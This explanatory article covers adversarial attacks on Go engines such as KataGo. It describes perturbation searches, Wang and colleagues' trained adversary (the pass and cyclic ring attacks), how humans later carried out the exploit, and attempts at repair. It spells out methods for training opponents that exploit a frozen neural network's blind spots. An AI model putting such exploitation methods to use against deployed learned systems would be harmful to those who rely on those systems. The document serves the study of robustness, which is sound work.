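In mirror Go, a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. If Black plays Q16, White plays D4. The copier needs no skill, because the copies are as good as the engine's own moves while the two halves of the board stay separate.

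If White copies to the end and Black takes the centre point, Black has 181 points and White 180. With 7½ points of komi, White wins by 6½. Black therefore has to break the symmetry, usually by starting a fight near the centre, where the two copies meet and moving first matters. Black can also copy after taking the centre first, which stops White from using it to break the symmetry. This loses under normal komi but wins by 8½ points if Black receives the komi instead.

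Self-play does little to prepare a program for mirror Go, because two copies of a program do not normally play it against each other. KataGo therefore has special code that detects copying and adjusts its choice of moves, without changing the network's evaluation. The adjustment is gentle in ordinary cases and stronger when Black copies with reversed komi. Version 1.10 improved the code. By default, it runs only when KataGo is playing a game, because it would distort the winning chances that KataGo reports in an analysis. Some programs play the top move from a KataGo analysis, so they lack this protection.

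### Stones that should change nothing

The errors with ladders and the Flying Dagger were found during play, but in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for errors automatically. They took positions from game records and added one or two stones that should have made no difference, mostly inside territory that one side had already secured. They then checked whether an engine that had chosen a good move in the original position now chose a losing one.

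Lan and colleagues used a stronger version of KataGo, with 800 visits per move, as the examiner. They counted an added stone as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points compared with a pass. They counted the engine's new move as a serious error if it lowered the estimate by at least 50 points. They also gave the examiner the best move from the original position, in case the added stones caused it to err too.

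In one example, KataGo could kill a large white group by playing E1. With stones added at B19 and P1, far from the fight, it instead played E11 to save four stones of its own and let the large group live.

The attack succeeded in at least 92 percent of games against each of four engines running without search: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. A game counted as a success if the attack found at least one suitable position in it. Wang and colleagues later estimated that a KataGo network without search plays like a weak professional, so these were serious errors, but not by a superhuman player. Against KataGo with search, Lan and colleagues used 19 of AlphaGo Zero's training games.

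| KataGo's visits per move | Success with one added stone | Success with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A little search did not protect KataGo, but 50 visits helped considerably, and KataGo normally uses far more than that in serious games. The errors were also rare. At 50 visits, the attack examined about 90,000 altered boards per game and succeeded in 13 of the 19 games, or roughly once per 130,000 boards.

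Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 cases from all the experiments. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in every case, quickly in 90 and after longer thought in the other 10. When told the correct move, they could recognise every error that the networks made without search, but only 70 percent of the errors made with search.

One cause was the networks' reliance on the most recent moves, which they receive as separate inputs. In the E1 example, White's last real move had been at E3, next to the fight. The added stones replaced E3 as the latest moves, and the network stopped favouring E1. It favoured E1 again when given E3 as the latest move. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves. This cut the success rate against KataGo without search from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent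 with two.

An opponent could hardly produce these boards in a game. The altered position has the same player to move as the original, so both players must have used a turn in between. The opponent can waste a move on a meaningless stone, but the engine must then waste one too, by passing or playing a meaningless stone, when in the original position it would have played the good move. An opponent could try to place useless stones earlier, but each would give the engine a free move elsewhere. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find such positions but not steer an engine into them, and suggested training an opponent to do this against a particular engine.

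## Programs trained to beat KataGo, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program to steer KataGo into its errors, a kind of opponent that Lan and colleagues had suggested in a paper that same year. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### Why self-play engines looked safe

This expectation came partly from theory. An engine that learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An idealised method called fictitious play avoids this by training each new version against the average of all earlier ones. If the earlier versions have played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the new version plays paper, which brings the average closer to a third each. In the long run the average settles there, and no opponent can exploit it. The same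 result holds for any finite game in which one side wins what the other loses, which in principle includes Go. But it requires the best possible reply at every step and no limit on the number of steps, which no real training run can provide.

If Go had no cycles, training against only the latest version would be enough, because a version that beat it would also beat all the older ones. Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to be rare among strong players. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, with the strongest at the narrow tip and a wide middle where many styles of similar strength beat one another in cycles. An engine needs varied training opponents to get past the wide part, but it needs fewer as it gets stronger. Tree search makes a Go engine fairly strong from the start, which could explain why plain self-play had worked so well.

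The evidence for full-size Go was thin. Czarnecki and colleagues tested their picture on a 3-by-3 board, using about 1,000 players made by varying the settings of standard search programs. For the full board they proved only that long cycles exist, and the proof relies on contrived strategies. Each strategy uses its first stones to encode an identification number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table fixed in advance.

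*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games played on Lichess in 2020. Cycles were most common around the ratings most players have, and rarer at high ratings. But neither sample included a player trained to beat one particular opponent, and such players are the most likely to reveal a cycle among the strongest players.

### An AlphaZero replica and a hand-built board

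Timbers and colleagues had already trained such a player against a replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits per move. Its training lasted 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero's.

The result left room for doubt because nobody knew how strong the replica was, and a clearly superhuman engine might have resisted the attack. DeepMind had not released the replica or tested it against humans. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs and got estimates ranging from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human.

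Wang's team took inspiration from a position that one member had built by hand to confuse KataGo. In the example they published, Black has several separate columns of stones and White has a large group on the right. If Black joins all the columns, they surround the white group and Black wins. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black has to join those two immediately. If White plays elsewhere, Black can join any pair. A human can follow this rule without calculating, but when KataGo played the position against itself, Black lost 40 percent of the games.

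One wrong answer is enough to lose, so a small error rate adds up. If White can make ten such threats and Black answers each correctly 95 percent of the time, Black survives all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and loses the other 40 percent. The position proves that KataGo can misplay an easy board, but nothing like it would occur in a real game. A useful attack has to start from an empty board, with KataGo choosing half the moves.

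### How the training worked

The victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The researchers froze it so that it could not learn from its losses. They could run it on any position but did not use its internal weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access.

The adversary's network began with random settings and needed only about a fiftieth of the victim's computing per position. Training repeated four steps:

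1. The adversary plays games against the victim, using 600 visits per move.
2. The training program keeps the positions in which it was the adversary's turn and discards the rest, because the adversary has to learn to beat the victim, not to imitate it.
3. The program adjusts the adversary's network towards the search results and the outcomes of the games, as in ordinary self-play.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, a stronger victim replaces the current one.

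The main change was in the search. An engine normally uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when it is playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead had the search draw the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network. Suppose a trap wins (+1) unless the victim finds the single correct reply, in which case it loses (−1), and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 5 percent. An ordinary search assumes good play by both sides, so its score for the trap sinks towards −1. The modified search scores it at

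0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

and the adversary plays it.

This method exactly models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that could take about 2.5 million evaluations (600 × 4,096) for a single move, so the researchers used this version only in some tests.

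Gradually increasing the victim's strength also gave the adversary opponents it could beat. A random player loses every game to a top KataGo network, so it can't learn from the results. Predicting score and ownership, as KataGo does, helps a little, but not enough. The KataGo project publishes networks from all stages of its training, so the researchers could start with a weaker one and move to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

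### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in research. That was 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. A human would call those stones dead. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules in use, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player, so the scattered stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

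KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost them all. It played on in the other three and won. After its last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. In fact, the adversary could win by an average of 86 points just by passing. KataGo's prediction was off by about 220 points, while the adversary's much smaller network typically predicted the score to within two. Since that network had learned to evaluate such boards, Wang and colleagues suspect that they hardly ever came up in KataGo's self-play.

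KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. It had trained under many rule sets, with the rules of each game as an input to its network. David Wu estimated that close variants of the rules in the experiment made up between a few percent and 20 percent of its training games. Some people thought KataGo had passed because it was playing as a human would, and that it would have won with human scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play.

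This shows the test was fair, but not that the weakness mattered much. An engine can pass too early and still judge correctly which stones are dead. A small amount of search also largely stopped the attack. The adversary won 15 percent of games when KataGo used eight visits. When the adversary modelled KataGo's search accurately, it won 88 percent at eight visits but only 8 percent at 16.

The rule against early passing stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the repaired KataGo. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. Without search, the repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The rule also made KataGo play games out, so another adversary would have to win on the board.

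### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the repaired KataGo, this time in 28 stages. It first played an early, small network without search, then progressed to the strongest network, and then played that network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

An expert player on the team studied sample games to see how the attack developed. The earliest wins followed no clear plan. After 220 million training steps, the adversary was leading KataGo to build large groups with few liberties. KataGo often filled one of a group's last two liberties to connect stones, and then lost the whole group. This tactic worked only against victims that did not search. From about 270 million steps, most of the groups the adversary captured were rings. Near 500 million steps, it began to beat victims that searched deeply.

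In this attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain that eventually closes into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. To save the ring, KataGo has to make two eyes, capture some of the stones inside or outside it, or break out. Otherwise the adversary fills the ring's liberties and captures it. A human can tell how urgent this is by counting liberties, but KataGo scores the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.

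Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against both versions of KataGo.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

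The last two figures are rough. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58 to 84 percent. Still, KataGo was an extremely strong opponent. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits and more than 600 rating points above the best human at 512. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary usually won or lost by a huge margin, because it either captured the ring or had given up most of the board for nothing. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has sample games against KataGo at ten million visits, including six the adversary won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and others it lost by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

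Training the adversary took 2,223 days of V100 time, about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, but less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo's training. Most of the computing went to running KataGo's own deep searches in the later stages. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computing, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

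Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. The team learned that Go engines misjudge rings only when the adversary began building them.

### From ring to capture

In a typical game, analysed by the team's expert, KataGo played Black with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move. White's first moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. On move 20, in one quarter of the board, White began a small group that looked dead by any normal standard. White made most of its other moves near the edge, which left the centre to Black.

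From move 74, White used the "dead" stones to help enclose the black stones around them. This took more than a hundred moves, and in that time Black's stones linked up into a ring. KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the ring just before move 189. According to the expert, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering.

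In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until the capture is near, and often collapses only one move before it. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. AlphaGo's estimate had stayed too high for eight plies after its mistake against Lee Sedol.

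The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost, in all of which it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but waited too long, in some cases because its search modeled KataGo as playing without search and so not defending. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though mostly with moves it might have played anyway to protect its lead.

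The attack needs space. The adversary built rings, and won, only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### Why more search did not save KataGo

To see whether more search would have helped, the expert picked ten positions from KataGo's games against an earlier version of the adversary. Each was KataGo's last chance to win that game. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight.

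The finished adversary had trained against deeper searches and set its traps further ahead. In 25 games that the earlier version won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In 25 games that the finished version won against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits to search each of five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

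The adversary exploits the search horizon, much as Friedel did when he moved his king to put a knight's loss beyond a chess computer's search. But a capture about eight moves away is not far for a search of a billion visits, so the network's evaluation is probably the larger problem. If the network scores the ring as safe, moves that defend it look unnecessary, and the search gives them few visits.

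The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More search than that did not help it either, and may have hurt it.

### Amateurs and other engines

The adversary played poorly against everyone else. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games. That is roughly the level of the hand-written programs of twenty years earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted that human opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attack did not transfer well between some of KataGo's own networks.

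The adversary also won some games against two other superhuman engines, without any training against them. It won eight of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits per move and five of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. These rates are low but far above what ordinary play would achieve for a program that lost to weak amateurs. In a LessWrong discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers worked out that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top human player would rank among the best 250 players in the world.

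Wu wrote in the same discussion that he had tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third engine, MiniGo, and that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The low rates therefore do not mean that the other engines judge rings much better. Wu thought an adversary trained against one of these engines would probably win consistently. Human players soon used the ring attack against several engines too.

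### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu's explanation starts with how information moves across the board, which is one point per layer, as with ladders. The network therefore has to count a large group's liberties from stone to stone. The simplest method is to take the count from the stone on one side, add the current stone's own liberties, and pass the total to the next stone.

In a line of 16 stones with four liberties, each touching a single stone, the counts passed along the line stop at its ends, and every stone ends up with the correct total of four. If the same stones form a ring, the border of a 5-by-5 square, and still have four liberties, the counts keep going round. After 40 layers, each stone has received contributions from 40 steps in both directions, or 80 stones in all, which is five times round the ring. Its total is therefore about 5 × 4 = 20 liberties. A group with that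 many liberties is usually safe, but this one has only four and may be about to die.

Wu compares this to a common programming mistake, in which code that moves through a network of connected points doesn't record which points it has visited. Such code may work on shapes that branch like a tree but go wrong on loops.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and nearly every game contains some. Wu thinks that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Miscounting them barely affects a network's results in self-play, so training does little to replace the simple method with a more complicated one. He was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right.

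The post's author was not convinced, because KataGo can solve other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this suggested the ring itself was the cause. He had found that in many positions the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons. In one pair of boards, they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most a point and did not affect which groups would live or how many liberties they had, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

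These tests are good evidence that the ring triggers the error, but they do not show that the network counts the same liberties several times. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that it might be counting eyes instead. Two eyes guarantee that a group lives, whereas many liberties do not. If the network counted one partial eye repeatedly around the ring, it would evaluate the group as almost certainly alive, which fits KataGo's 99 percent estimates better.

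Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network, where each layer produces 256 maps of the board, called channels. When they compared boards with and without a complete ring, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, though the boards differed by only a stone or two. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out. The same channels also changed in a KataGo network that had since trained on ring positions.

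This suggests roughly where the network treats rings differently, but not what the channels compute. The researchers caution that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

Wu's account depends partly on the type of network. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, and Wu said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Wang's group later trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. That engine was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a transformer might learn a faulty count of its own.

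The other part of Wu's account, the lack of rings in the training games, applies to both types of network. It also explains why self-play did not correct the error as David Silver of DeepMind had expected. To build the ring, a player has to make dozens of moves that KataGo's network scores as bad, with an estimated chance of winning below 1 percent for much of the game. The player benefits only at the end, when the ring is captured. A copy of KataGo searching for its best move would choose other moves long before then.

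## People beating Go programs, 2023 to 2026

A cyclic attack needs dozens of moves that look bad, but a person who knows how it ends can play them deliberately. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned to do this by studying the adversary's games, and then beat several programs without a computer's help. According to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he was a 6-dan amateur when he played in tournaments, roughly equivalent to an International Master in chess.

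### Pelrine's games

Pelrine played his longest series on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a bot that ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection with his team. The bot held a 9-dan rank and was the strongest on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the research project's website. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With so few games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68 percent to nearly 100 percent.

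Pelrine then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. If one stone makes up for one rank, a 6-dan player who gives nine stones should be about level with a 4-kyu player, who is far weaker than this bot. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any human or program. The nine-stone win is therefore the best evidence that Pelrine won by using an exploit, not by being stronger than people had assumed.

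More search did not stop Pelrine either. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was a new one that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and it should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. The games at 100,000 visits are only examples, so they can't be used to estimate a win rate. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

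Reports of Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games left out details about his opponent. The Financial Times published the figure in February 2023 in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, which said that Pelrine had played without direct computer support. On the forum Life in 19x19, RobertJasiek remarked in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the story left it unclear which program had lost. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* then named the opponent as KataGo, without mentioning that all 15 games were against one KGS bot. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* did the same and called the result the first human win over AI since 2016, although Lee Sedol had beaten HanDol in 2019 with two handicap stones.

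### How a person carries out the attack

Pelrine follows the adversary's plan. He makes a group for the engine to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones the engine has formed around it. He has to make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he did not hold enough of the rest of the board.

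The LessWrong post advises players to give the inner group barely enough room to live, or to start from stones that already look dead. The outer stones do not need two eyes, as long as they stop the ring from breaking out. The player should then start filling the ring's liberties, even if counting suggests the engine will win the capturing race.

Suppose the ring has 12 liberties and the stones around it have six. The human moves first and needs 12 moves to capture the ring. An engine that answered every move would easily win the race, because it needs only six moves to capture the surrounding stones. But if it scores the ring as safe and spends only one move in three on the fight, it will have made at most four of those six moves when the human captures the ring.

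The next table gives the move numbers at which Pelrine reached each stage in four of his games.

| Opponent | Inner group or frame of the ring ready | Ring surrounded | Engine resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

The engine's good moves can help the attacker. By move 95 of the KataGo game, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. But the attack is unsound by ordinary standards, and in the Leela Zero and nine-stone games the engines could have stopped it but played elsewhere until it was too late. After Pelrine had finished surrounding the ring, Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the groups outside. The bot in the nine-stone game could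 easily have made two eyes inside the ring or captured important white stones.

The exact moves matter little because the engine misjudges a kind of shape that can arise in many different games. Wu found that engines misjudged rings whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between it and the inner group. A player can therefore build the ring wherever the board allows and change plans as the engine replies. By contrast, Lee's wedge against AlphaGo worked in only one position, and the player who beat Leela with the Philidor Countergambit had to wait for Leela to enter the right opening. According to Wang's team, theirs was the first exploit to beat top programs consistently, even when the programs searched deeply, without repeating a particular sequence of moves.

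### Other players and other programs

Wang and colleagues report that people other than Pelrine have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, the open-source program Sai and Tencent's Fine Art, which shows that the weakness was widespread. They do not say how many games these players won or lost, so their account does not show how reliably the attack worked for them.

The evidence about Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, is weaker. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed Golaxy, Fine Art and KataGo all misjudging prepared positions with rings. One of the researchers cautioned in the LessWrong discussion that this does not prove a person could build such a ring against Golaxy from an empty board. The video's maker also seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones, which would repeat Pelrine's most striking result.

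A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* says that most people who try the attack succeed less often than Pelrine because they have not practised it enough. Ordinary games offer little practice. Wu says that a notable case arises in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the news in the Go world.

The same commenter noticed that once people have a winning position, they usually remove every chance for the engine to save itself, while the trained adversary leaves some open. This does little harm against KataGo, whose replies the adversary learned to predict, but another engine may happen to play a saving move without detecting the danger. This could be one reason Pelrine won two thirds of his games against Leela Zero while the adversary won only 6 percent. Leela Zero also used about ten times as many visits against the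 adversary as against Pelrine.

### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026, Ke Jie, who had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be incompetent. According to a Chinese news report, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (Sanyan Caijing, 2026), he said that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could copy the method. The human plays messy moves, the engine follows along, and it gradually loses, even with a nine-stone handicap. Ke called this a bug, not a win by real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known of it.

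The report mentions no game in which Ke used the method himself, so his statement, though informed, adds no new result to the documented games. His description closely matches the cyclic attack, including the weak adversary and the nine stones, so he was probably passing on what others had found. It is also unclear which current program he meant, and KataGo's developers had been training it on ring positions since December 2022.

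Bad play alone is not enough to beat KataGo when it searches. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that played random moves, played around the edge of the board, or copied the opponent's moves in mirror image. The edge player did best, winning 45 percent of games when the original KataGo had Black and did not search. None of the programs did well once KataGo used even four search visits per move. The cyclic attack also looks like incompetent play, but its odd moves have to produce a ring that the attacker can capture.

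Ke's remark about AlphaGo is plausible because AlphaGo used the same general kind of network as the programs that misjudge rings of stones, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A month before Ke's livestream, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Seoul without using the ring attack. He received two handicap stones, and KataGo, playing White, received only half a point of komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that this advantage is worth about 18.5 points. Professionals had often played top programs with two stones, but mostly in casual games at a minute per move. Shin played for large prizes and received 250 million won and a car.

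The time limits also favoured Shin. The Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo, running on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's third move was so unusual that Shin felt all his preparation had become useless, and he said he wanted to ask for a restart. He avoided fights and made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. On move 90 he pushed forward slightly inaccurately, and after KataGo's reply he had to kill a white group in the centre. He failed, took further risks and resigned after losing a large group of his own. The rules allowed him to resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

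For the second game, two days later, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, the complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs. According to the newspaper's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted a long, known sequence that would fill part of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. During a fierce middlegame fight he thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4½ points after 299 moves.

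KataGo opened differently in the third game, on 21 July. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026), a Chinese report based on one from the Yonhap news agency, Shin replied with solid moves and both players mainly took territory. He attacked on move 80, built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre and turned it into territory. He then kept checking the score until the end and won by 11½ points.

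PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo and dated this to 21 July, but Shin had already won a game on 19 July. Pelrine had also beaten KataGo without a handicap in 2023, and PC Gamer had reported on his wins.

### Exploit, style or strength

Shin had a handicap and did not rely on any error that KataGo makes reliably, so his wins were not an exploit. Morse says adversarial tricks played no part in the match. The Flying Dagger had once been a weak point of Go programs, but Shin did not choose it to provoke a mistake. He expected KataGo to play it well and had memorised good replies from KataGo's own analysis.

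Knowing the sequence helped Shin because a weaker player loses a little on most moves. Suppose he lost an average of 0.2 points per move over 120 moves of his own. He would lose 24 points, more than his starting lead of 18½. If he played 30 of those moves from memory without loss, he would lose only 18 points and win by half a point.

In chess, the engine usually had an opening book, and the human played odd moves to escape it. Here Shin was the one who had prepared, and KataGo's odd third move in the first game made his preparation useless.

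Avoiding fights was partly an anti-computer style. The Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent assumes it already has an answer, which affects both his nerves and his choice of moves. But quiet play also makes sense with a large lead against a stronger human. David Navara had followed similar rules when Leela started without a knight. Morse says Shin knowingly gave up some points to simplify the position. In the third game he lost about seven points this way, but his lead was large enough to cover them.

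KataGo also has a setting for handicap games, which was apparently off during the match. The setting makes it try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer wrongly. Its developers trained it to do this by playing copies that searched more against copies that searched less. Without the setting, KataGo would have chosen its moves as if Shin were as strong as itself. Morse thinks KataGo might have won the second game with the setting on. The sponsors plan to turn it on for a match in 2027 and to let KataGo calculate while its opponent is thinking.

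Even so, Shin had to play extremely well. He had said before the match that he had never won a practice game against AI with two stones, only with three. Morse estimates that Fine Art wins about 90 percent of its two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. Shin may therefore have been much stronger than a typical professional, as his ranking suggests, or the conditions may have been easier than in Fine Art's games. Three games cannot separate the two explanations. He did not need the Flying Dagger to win, since his larger victory came without it. The handicap, careful play and his own strength explain the result better than any special weakness in KataGo.

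### Whether the programs are superhuman

Pelrine's games led to a dispute over whether Go programs should be called superhuman. The LessWrong poster argued that they probably should not, since a strong human could beat the best of them. A commenter objected that the human had merely carried out a strategy that a computer had found after extensive training. The poster replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that someone who beat Magnus Carlsen by using a flaw a computer had found in one of his openings would still have beaten him.

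The commenter answered that it would be a borderline case if someone could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it. This is closer to what happened with KataGo, because the adversary trained against a frozen copy of it. But Pelrine had no copy to consult during his games. He won with a plan he had learned beforehand and adapted as he played.

The researchers were not consistent in how they used the word "superhuman" for these programs. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) used it without qualification in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. *Beyond the Board*, a later article from the same group, refers to "supposedly superhuman" programs and, in the next sentence, to "far superhuman" systems.

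Shin's match supports calling KataGo superhuman in ordinary play. Shin, the strongest human player, had a large head start and much more thinking time, and still lost one game badly. Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman", although he thinks Shin was better at reading out sequences of moves in all three games. He thinks KataGo's advantage was that it judged the resulting positions more accurately.

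Morse also thinks that a perfect player who knew nothing of KataGo's errors would finish at most about 14 points ahead of it. Yet the trained adversary beat an earlier KataGo by as much as 167½ points. Both figures could be right even if KataGo had not improved in between, because a perfect player has no need to build a ring that a sound opponent would save, just as perfect play in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing from an opponent who favours rock. An engine that plays almost perfectly can therefore still lose to an opponent who knows its errors.

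Morse finds such attacks uninteresting because every player, including Shin, makes errors, and developers can train KataGo on any that people find. But a human who lost a huge group this way would probably watch for the trick next time. JBXKata005 kept losing ring-shaped groups to the same opponent because its network did not learn between games. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to play good Go, but in 2023 a human could still beat it.

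## Attempts to remove the cyclic weakness, 2022 to 2026

David Wu began training KataGo on rings in December 2022. As with the Flying Dagger, he started some self-play games from chosen positions, here hand-written ones in which a cyclic attack was already under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the share of these games at 0.08 percent. Wu had estimated that large rings in danger arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the added games increased the number of such rings by at least 80 percent. Online players later found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

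### How the first repair held up

The repair took several hundred million training steps to have much effect, but then it stopped the original adversary almost completely. A network released in May 2023 won 94.1 percent of games against that adversary without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website. When the network used search, the adversary won none of 400 games.

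Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. After another 168 million steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) when the network used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5 percent) when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but it built them in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, wanted to know whether any defence could hold against an opponent that could adapt. They used Wang's method to attack three defences: KataGo's hand-chosen positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network.

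They also compared the computing used to train the adversary with that used to train the victim. Training a second copy of the victim would take the same amount of computing, and the copy would win half its games against the original, so an attack counts as efficient only if it wins often with much less. The computing figures in the table include all the earlier versions that each adversary started from.

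| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's cost | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original, retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | original, retrained | 13% | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | gift attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | second retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
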